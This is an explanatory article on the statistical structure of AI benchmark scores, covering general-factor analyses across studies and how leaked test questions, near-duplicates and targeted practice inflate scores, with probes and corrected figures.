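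Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. Researchers usually standardise the columns first, giving each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. In the example, the best weights are 0.56 for knowledge, 0.61 for instruction following and 0.56 for agentic performance. This sum, called the first principal component, is close to a plain average and accounts for 91% of the variation.

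The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Its weights are 0.71 for knowledge, 0 for instruction following and −0.71 for agentic performance, and it accounts for the other 9%. This small share includes the main difference between models X and Y, which score about the same on the knowledge test but are 22 points apart on the agentic test.

Knowledge and agentic performance both rise from W to Z, so the minus sign doesn't mean that knowledge harms agentic performance. If all the weights in the first component are positive, every later component must mix positive and negative weights, so it describes what a model is good at relative to its own overall level.

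Factor analysis is a related method that separates what tests share from what is peculiar to each. It treats a standardised score z as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus a remainder e that belongs to that test alone:

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + e

The weights λ are called loadings. Suppose there is only one factor, with loadings of 0.9 for an agentic test and 0.8 for a knowledge test. The two tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the agentic scores, and the other 19% is either error or something only that test measures. The variance that the factors account for is called the common variance. If nearly every test loads strongly on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor.

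Either method can produce as many components or factors as the researcher requests, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is its variance in units where one standardised test counts as 1. The eigenvalues in the example are 2.72 and 0.28. In a common method called parallel analysis, researchers generate many random tables of the same size and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than almost all of those from the random tables. Small tables produce large eigenvalues by chance, so this rule can miss a real second ability when there are few models.

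### A single ability score for each model

Epoch AI's ECI assumes from the start that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope depends on how much the test's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

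The formula has a simple consequence for gains between generations. The log-odds of the expected score is α(C − D), so when ability rises from C₁ to C₂,

log-odds gain = α(C₂ − C₁)

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's ability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65, a difference of 0.88. On a test with a slope of 2, this difference predicts a log-odds gain of 1.76, which is almost exactly GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. On a test with a slope of 1, the same difference predicts half that gain. Uneven gains are therefore compatible with a single ability, even when we measure them in log-odds.

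If a single ability determines scores on two tests, and scores on test A rise twice as fast with that ability as scores on test B, every new model should gain twice as much on A as on B. DeepSeek's two updates in 2025 seem to break this rule. The V3 update gained 0.27 on Aider Polyglot and 0.47 on GPQA Diamond, while the R1 update gained 0.64 and 0.21. But the standard error of each gain on GPQA Diamond is about 0.2, so chance could explain the reversal. Detecting a second ability requires many models or much longer tests.

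Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The formula can be used to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. But the comparison depends on assuming a single ability. If most of a model's published scores are for programming, its estimated ability may be a poor guide to its factual knowledge.

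Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and they looked at where the predictions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models had the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that developers optimise their models for different things.

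### How shared progress creates a general factor

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model's rank on one test predicted its rank on a test in another category almost as well as on a test in the same category. One passage of the analysis reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", which don't correspond to agentic, instruction-following and knowledge tests. Some pairs of tests had only five models in common.

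Correlations this high don't require a shared ability, because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose that two scores, X and Y, each consist of a common time trend T and an independent part:

- X = T + e₁
- Y = T + e₂

If the trend T has a variance of 4 and each independent part has a variance of 1, then each score has a variance of 5 and the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Subtracting the trend from both scores leaves only the independent parts, whose correlation is zero. The first principal component of twelve such tests would account for (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12, or 82%, of the total variance, even though the tests have only the date in common.

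How closely tests agree therefore depends heavily on the range of the models' release dates. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon data, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete and run from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more between tests that only recent models have taken.

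### Twelve tests on one leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard data from 6 July 2026 to try to separate the effect of time from that of a shared ability. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, so differences between developers' harnesses don't affect the comparison.

Zhu kept twelve tests and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one effort setting. Four of the tests, which the paper calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve tests, and the main results depend on them.

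Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before the analysis. File timestamps show that the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, though the public deposit came later. Two hypotheses passed, one failed and one had a mixed result.

The first prediction, that one factor would dominate, held. In an analysis with three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, well above the 50% threshold. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, because the second eigenvalue was 0.91 and random tables of this size can produce values up to about 1.57. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, close to the 82% in the invented case where the tests share only a time trend.

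Zhu then examined how much of the general factor's dominance came from release dates. Date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor, enough to meet the pass mark. After Zhu removed the linear time trend from every test and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points that narrowly missed the 15-point pass mark. The miss means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points. We can't tell from these data whether release dates explain a large part of the factor's dominance or none of it.

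The result also depends on what counts as one model. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the adjustment lowered the factor's share by 24.1 points from 90.2%. In both versions a single factor still dominated afterward, unlike in the invented example, where nothing would remain.

Removing the time trend also removes some real progress, because newer models have better training data and methods. The adjusted figures measure how models differ from what one would expect for their release date. This is useful for choosing between two current models, but it leaves out most of the change from one generation to the next.

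### Where instruction following and factual knowledge fall

Zhu also predicted that the four economic tests would form a factor of their own after the date adjustment. This hypothesis failed, because parallel analysis again supported only one factor. A pattern did appear when Zhu extracted three factors anyway. The table shows the loadings for nine of the tests:

| Test | Agentic factor | Academic factor | Hard-reasoning factor |
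|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

(A loading can exceed 1 here because the factors correlate with one another.)

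IFBench, the instruction-following test, has almost the same loadings as GPQA Diamond, a science exam, and AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, groups with the agentic tests, so the three kinds of test don't form three groups. Because the factors are strongly correlated, models that are good at agentic work for their release date also tend to do better on IFBench. But among models that are equal on the other two factors, those that score higher on the agentic factor tend to do better on AA-Omniscience but not on IFBench.

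Anthropic's models may explain part of this. The leaderboard's AA-Omniscience score subtracts points for wrong answers, which favors models that decline to answer when unsure, as recent Claude models often do. Claude models also do well on agentic tests and poorly on IFBench. A few model families with this pattern could produce a factor even if recall and agentic ability have no deeper link. Zhu's analysis didn't test this explanation.

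The loadings are also uncertain, with the interval for τ²-Bench on the agentic factor running from 0.10 to 0.78. Two of the correlations between factors are about 0.7, so even in this version of the analysis the factors share a strong common component. When Zhu instead grouped the tests directly by their correlations, ten of the twelve, including GPQA Diamond, fell into one block, while IFBench and τ²-Bench branched off separately. The safest conclusion is that IFBench scores follow the agentic tests less closely than scores on most academic tests do.

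### Predicting a test from the others

Zhu's fourth hypothesis was about prediction. If a single ability explained all the scores, a model's average on eleven tests would predict its score on the twelfth as well as any more detailed summary. Zhu left out each economic test in turn and predicted its scores both from the average of the remaining tests and from three factors that summarise them. The factors were calculated only from the models used to fit each prediction, so the models being predicted couldn't influence them.

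The average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The three factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, which supported the hypothesis. They clearly improved the fit for three of the four economic tests, but the result for τ²-Bench was compatible with no improvement.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Another linear method gave nearly the same result. With two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the data at cut-off values, the three factors predicted worse than the average on all four tests. The error roughly doubled with one of these methods, the random forest.

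The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods were less accurate even with the simple average, and 96 configurations are too little data to favor such flexible methods. But Zhu's plan didn't specify which method to use, and a reader who trusted only the tree methods would conclude that one number is enough.

Even the linear result doesn't show that agentic work is a separate ability. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other tests, by slightly more on average. When Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1 scores, the remaining tests still included Terminal-Bench Hard, a closely related set of tasks that the paper classifies as scientific coding. A three-factor prediction can give more weight to closely related tests, while an average weights every test equally. Zhu notes that leaving out all the economic tests at once would be a stricter check.

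The improvement is small in practice, but it bears on whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several. Parallel analysis tests whether a second factor is large enough to stand out from noise in a small table, whereas the prediction test can detect a much weaker pattern. Scores can therefore be nearly one-dimensional and still contain consistent differences between kinds of task.

### Claude's distinctive profile

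Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights on all the main tests, from GPQA Diamond to SWE-bench Verified, and explained about half of the variance.

The second component had large positive weights on four agentic tests, including OSWorld and OSUniverse, in which a model operates a computer. Its large negative weights were on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, while the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

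Later components describe a model's strengths relative to its overall level. GPT-5 was strong overall, but its lead was greater in mathematics and vision than in agentic tasks, so its position doesn't mean it was bad at them. We can learn little from the component about factual recall or instruction following, because none of the tests with the largest weights measured either.

The evidence for this component is fairly weak. In the parallel analysis, it was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models. If Claude models have similar scores on the tests they were run on, this procedure makes their estimated scores similar too.

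Still, Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors, and the pattern matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. It may not last, since GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table from September 2026. A component like this probably reflects what particular companies had worked on by a certain date, and it could change as their priorities change.

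### Model size, knowledge and instruction following

Two studies of the effect of model size used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested more than 4,000 open-weight models before closing it to new entries in March 2025. The leaderboard had six tests, none of them agentic.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general ability g, a second ability s that is specific to the test, and the difficulty b of the question:

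log-odds of a correct answer = a₁g + a₂s − b

The weights a₁ and a₂ differ from question to question. Because s contains only what g leaves unexplained, researchers can check whether a change helps with one test beyond its effect on all of them. Hardy and colleagues estimated the effects of model size and several kinds of training, while allowing for differences between the people and companies that submitted the models.

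| Change | General ability | Specific to MMLU-Pro | Specific to IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | +0.52 | −0.08 |
| Instruction tuning or a chat template | −0.22 | +0.08 | +1.82 |

Larger models had more general ability, and they scored higher on MMLU-Pro, the test with the most factual content, than that ability alone would predict. Size had almost no such additional effect on IFEval, where the type of training mattered far more. This agrees with the training experiments, in which factual recall depended on model size and instruction following depended on what developers trained for.

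Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Hardy and colleagues give each one a reliability between 0 and 1, which compares the effect with how much it varied when they repeated the analysis on different samples of questions. The reliability is 0.97 for the effect of model size on general ability and 0.99 for the effect of instruction tuning on IFEval, but only 0.57 for the effect of model size on the MMLU-Pro ability, where the effect was 0.52 and typically varied by about 0.45. Hardy and colleagues call this evidence rigorous, which seems too strong. MMLU-Pro also requires reasoning, so this ability isn't purely factual knowledge.

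Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the six tests at random and fitted the models again. The more flexible structures still matched the data well, so a good fit doesn't prove that a factor named after a test represents the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used scores from the same leaderboard but was much more sceptical about general ability. The study covers 4,395 models and 19 groups of reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's six tests. A standard factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it is mostly a stand-in for size.

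Kearns's figures only partly support that conclusion. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between puzzle groups from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained. In Kearns's preferred model, the 72% factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But that model both added size as a cause and converted the scores to a scale similar to log-odds. When Kearns converted the scores without adding size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor broke up because of the change of scale, not the allowance for size.

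Hardy and colleagues and Kearns disagree partly about what to call the same fact. If larger models are better at nearly everything, Hardy and colleagues treat size as a cause of general ability, while Kearns considers "general ability" a misleading name for size. The first description seems more useful for comparing model generations, because a developer that builds a larger model and gets better results on all 19 groups of puzzles has made a real gain under either description.

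### Has the general factor become weaker?

If developers specialise more than they used to, the general factor should explain less of the variation among recent models than among older ones. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has happened. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across the 19 models with results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

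Krakauer then divided the models by release date and analyzed their scores on four of the tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onward, when the first reasoning models appeared. He interprets the decline as a sign that a second ability, related to extended reasoning, was emerging.

These three periods contained only eight, seven and four models. By a rough calculation, if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the figure for the last period is almost uninformative. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. A decline also has simpler explanations. Models released within a few months of one another differ less in overall ability, and by late 2024 several of these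 tests were near saturation, so chance accounts for more of the remaining differences.

Another way to look for change is to repeat the analysis as each model is added in order of release. On the four tests, the first component then peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This decline is much smaller, but the older models stay in the sample and would partly hide any recent change.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation under the general factor, but the negative average is a result of the arithmetic. The first component was nearly a plain average of the five tests. Subtracting an average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so their correlations must average about −0.25.

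The grouping of the tests is more informative, because arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs stay positively correlated. Scores on the two hardest tests, in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still rose and fell together, as did scores on school mathematics and simple programming. The same groups appeared when Krakauer removed the time trend instead. For those models, difficulty or the need for long reasoning seems to have divided the tests more than subject did.

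Krakauer, Kearns and Zhu each measured how much of the shared pattern survives after removing a variable that drives scores upward:

| Study | Variable removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between puzzle groups | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |

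The rows use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but in each case the shared pattern weakened but remained large. Models of the same age or size still differ in how good they are overall.

### One deep ability or many trained together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for this persistent general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all at about the same time because customers want all of them.

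The history of AI has examples that resemble both separate abilities and a single general one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could beat the best human players but do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict text from the web overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Correlations between test scores can't establish whether the tests measure one ability or several. In the earlier formulas, X = T + e₁ and Y = T + e₂, the shared part T could be one ability that grows over time, or it could be the total amount that developers spend on training, which pays for separate work on X and on Y. Both interpretations give a correlation of 0.8 and the same components and factors. Removing the time trend doesn't help, because it removes T in either case. The correlation that remains among models of the same age could also have either explanation, since some developers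 have larger budgets than others. Adding more models and tests would only make the estimates of these correlations more precise.

If a single ability governs performance on all three kinds of test, training a model only on agentic tasks should also raise its instruction-following and knowledge scores, whereas if the abilities are separate, only its agentic scores should rise. Most of the training experiments fit separate abilities better, since practice with tools or mathematics generally didn't make models better at following instructions. However, these experiments used small models and narrow training, and larger models may carry more over from one task to another.

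In Hardy and colleagues' data, larger models had higher general ability after accounting for the type of training. This fits the deep reading better, because it suggests that developers can improve many scores at once without separate work on each. But the comparison is observational, and larger models may also have had more or better training data.

Instruction following seems the clearest candidate for a partly separate ability. It depended little on model size in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, and IFBench was somewhat distinct from the other tests in Zhu's. The best IFBench scores also barely changed in 2026 while agentic scores rose, as expected under the contingent reading if developers were concentrating on agentic work. Factual recall is harder to classify because it grows with model size, as general ability does, but hardly improves with better training at a fixed size.

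Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. It gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. This spending isn't decisive evidence either, because training on many specialised tasks might also produce skills that carry over to others. The answer affects the cost of progress, because if abilities are separate, developers have to pay for gains on each test separately, and scores could stop rising wherever they stop investing.

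A more direct test would use a task that developers haven't trained for and check whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on it. They should if the deep reading is right, but might not if the contingent reading is. Zhu's prediction test can't settle this because developers could prepare for its twelve prominent tests. Epoch AI proposes using an unusual benchmark free of contamination, but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests on which leading models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

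## Leaked, altered and unseen tasks: how much of a gain is specific to the test

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether a higher score comes from a better skill or from familiarity with the test. Familiarity has three common sources. The training data may include the test questions themselves, so that the model can recite the answers. The data may also include near-duplicates, with different wording but the same solution. Or the developer may have trained the model heavily on the same type of task, without using any question from the test.

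To tell these apart, researchers change the questions and see how much of the gain survives. In the simplest case, one would expect this pattern:

| Source of the gain | Same questions, reworded | New questions of the same kind | Other tests of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Near-duplicates | Kept | Partly kept | Mostly lost |
| Practice on the task type | Kept | Kept | Mostly lost |
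| A more general skill | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Experiments have produced exceptions to most of these rows. It is also hard to tell near-duplicates from practice by scores alone, because both can help a model with new questions of the same kind. The only way to be sure is to search the training data, which few developers release.

### A probe for leaked questions

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked questions in four base models, meaning models that have had pre-training but no post-training. The models came from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, and the probe covered 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programs. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 school-level science questions, it works as follows:

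1. The researchers give the model five solved examples, followed by one test question.
2. They switch off the usual stopping rules, so the model keeps writing after its answer until it reaches 1,024 tokens.
3. A base model tends to continue in the same format, with more questions and answers. A program compares these with the test set, leaving out the questions that were already in the prompt.
4. A test question counts as leaked only if the model writes the whole question, all the options and the correct answer together. The program ignores differences in capitals and spacing, but a paraphrase doesn't count.
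5. After repeating this for every test question, the researchers divide the number of different leaked questions by the size of the test.

In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more in the order of the test set, 14 of which matched completely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, it reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. The prompt contains no part of the reproduced question, so a match is hard to explain unless the question was in the training data.

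The table shows the percentage of each test that leaked, for six of the 20 tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

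GPQA-Main is the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes.

The probe can falsely indicate a leak when a test's questions resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. The probe flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test as leaked for each of the four models, and Qin and colleagues don't count this as evidence of a leak.

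Missing a leak is probably the more common error, because a model may have trained on a question without reciting it word for word. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that a model never trained on the questions. The strict matching rule makes missed leaks more likely. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but sometimes different reference solutions, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the problem statements, but only 6.1% together with the exact solution.

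The probe shows that some 2026 models contain large parts of popular tests and that others apparently don't. It gives no evidence of a trend, despite the paper's title, because the researchers didn't run it on earlier base models from the same companies.

### How many points the leaks added

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked question as wrong but keeping it in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell only from 77.95 to 76.48, and about a third of that drop came from WinoGrande.

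Giving zero credit for leaked questions overcorrects, because it assumes that the model would have failed all of them without the leak. DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% on OpenBookQA with no detected leak. ERNIE would presumably have answered most of these easy questions correctly too, but its corrected score is 14.2%.

The published figures allow a milder correction, which is to score ERNIE only on the questions it didn't reproduce. If L is the share that leaked and Z is the score with zero credit for leaks, then

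score on the remaining questions = Z / (1 − L)

| Test | ERNIE's original score | Zero credit for leaks | Remaining questions only | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 88.4–95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% | 71.7–85.3% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 47.5–50.9% |

On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have made almost no difference to the score, because the test was already easy. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the leaked questions and 50% of the ones it didn't reproduce, where it was level with its competitors. By this estimate, the leak added about 9 points to its score.

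The milder method probably corrects too little, because if the whole test was in the training data, ERNIE may also have learned from questions it didn't recite in the probe. Leakage therefore likely contributed between 9 points and the 26 points that the zero-credit method subtracts on GPQA-Main.

Another check is to compare the models on the seven of the 20 tests with hardly any detected leaks, where no model reproduced more than 0.4% of the questions. ERNIE averages 83.9% on those seven, 1.9 points ahead of Tencent's model in second place. Across all 20 tests, ERNIE leads the runner-up by about 5 points. So ERNIE probably isn't the weakest of the four models, despite the zero-credit ranking, but leaks may account for much of its lead.

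### How many copies a model needs to see

A single copy of a test in trillions of words of training text might have no visible effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect depends on the number of copies. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a solution to each one instead of choosing an option.

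With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of clean models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so a leading model might need far fewer than 100 to reach it.

The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. In each case, scores fell back to nearly zero at every dose, so the models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. However, models this small can't solve MATH problems even with clean training, so they had little skill to build on. A larger model might learn something general from the same solutions.

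Memorised solutions were also fragile. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little or no contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell more on longer solutions, presumably because one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest, and a longer text has more chances for one. Multiple-choice tests lack this protection against memorisation because the model only has to remember one short answer.

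More fresh text during pre-training diluted the effect of the leak. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made models that had not seen the test better at predicting its solutions, but made models that had seen more than 10 copies worse, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Leaks in a base model may therefore have a smaller effect on the finished product, which has had much further training.

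### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Developers usually try to keep test questions out of the training data by deleting passages that share a string of words or characters with them. This misses rewritten versions of the questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these near-duplicates are in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. The paper counted an item as a near-duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing.

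The search covered 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB of text in total. A program converted each passage and test question into a list of numbers representing its content, then selected the passages closest to each question. A language model then classified each selected passage as a duplicate or not. The researchers checked 190 of these classifications by hand and found that the model had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed many of the partial matches, so the search probably undercounted duplicates.

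Even so, every MBPP problem had at least one near-duplicate, as did 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. No single filter that developers have described in their reports removed more than 6.5% of these near-duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

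To find out how near-duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-duplicates of one half. They then scored the model on both halves and on a related control test. The third test, MuSR, asks multi-step reasoning questions about short stories.

| Test and training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control test |
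|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, near-duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
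| MBPP, near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, questions with no duplicates in the training set showed the full gain of more than 20 points. Unlike in the simplest case, this happened even when the duplicates of other questions were exact copies. A developer who held back half the questions to detect contamination would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the gain covers new questions from the same test but not a related test. The control results only weakly support the claim that the gain doesn't extend to a related test. On the MuSR control, a set of detective puzzles, the model scored 28%, and random guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement might not have shown up. On MBPP, near-duplicates raised the score on the control test, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, about twice the standard error, and the extra examples seem to have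 been useful programming practice. On ZebraLogic, near-duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered the score by more than 8 points.

Training on passages that were similar to the test questions, but not duplicates, produced no such gains, so sharing a solution with a test question seems to matter more than sharing its topic. But the duplicates came with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better worked answers led to larger gains, so part of the improvement may come from imitating good reasoning in the test's format.

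Those experiments used far more duplicates than a real training set would contain. For a more realistic version, the researchers started from their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are near-duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with near-duplicates of half of the MuSR questions, four for each question. After ten passes through the data, scores on the other half were higher than without the duplicates by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

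Gains of this size are as large as many gains between model generations, but the amount of near-duplicate data was fairly high for a single test. MuSR had no natural near-duplicates in Olmo's data, so the rate comes from a different benchmark, and near-duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the training set. A commercial training set may cover many tests at once and contain much other data.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection to this line of research that developers may no longer aim for skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and may instead try to include every common task in the training data. A user whose tasks resemble the training examples would then benefit from the gain, however narrow it is. They accept this possibility, but answer that developers should then say openly that the test no longer measures performance on unseen problems.

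### Practice on a fixed list of constraints

Instruction-following tests are especially easy to train for, because a program that checks a constraint can also generate unlimited training tasks. A developer can train a model on new prompts with IFEval's 25 constraint types without using any question from the test. By 2025 some very small models roughly matched GPT-4's original IFEval score, but they probably had not caught up with it at following instructions in general.

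The leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues also found that instruction tuning was associated with higher IFEval-specific ability but not with higher general ability. Some of that increase is bound to be real improvement, since a base model hasn't learned to respond to a request by carrying it out.

Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models did much worse on IFBench's new constraint types than on IFEval's. The models may have over-practised IFEval's types, or the new ones may be harder. A training experiment avoids this ambiguity because the test stays the same and only the practice changes. The researchers wrote 29 training types separate from the 58 in the test, and found that reinforcement learning with checking programs improved scores on the unseen types too. Practice on some constraints can therefore carry over to new ones.

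IFBench is now also public, and developers can write training tasks for its 58 constraint types as easily as they could for the original 25. A future jump in IFBench scores would need the same check with unpublished constraints.

### Altered programming tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the idea of changed questions to agentic tests. It consists of 89 tasks from DeepSWE with small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as a rule that file names must be in lower case. The reference solutions and tests change to match. According to Qin and colleagues, Lo and Lo found that many agents scored far lower on the altered tasks. Qin's team repeated the comparison with two models and a single harness:

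| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 0.89 |

If we treat the 89 tasks as independent, each drop is about two standard errors or slightly more. Comparing the two versions task by task would probably make the result more certain, because they share most of their content.

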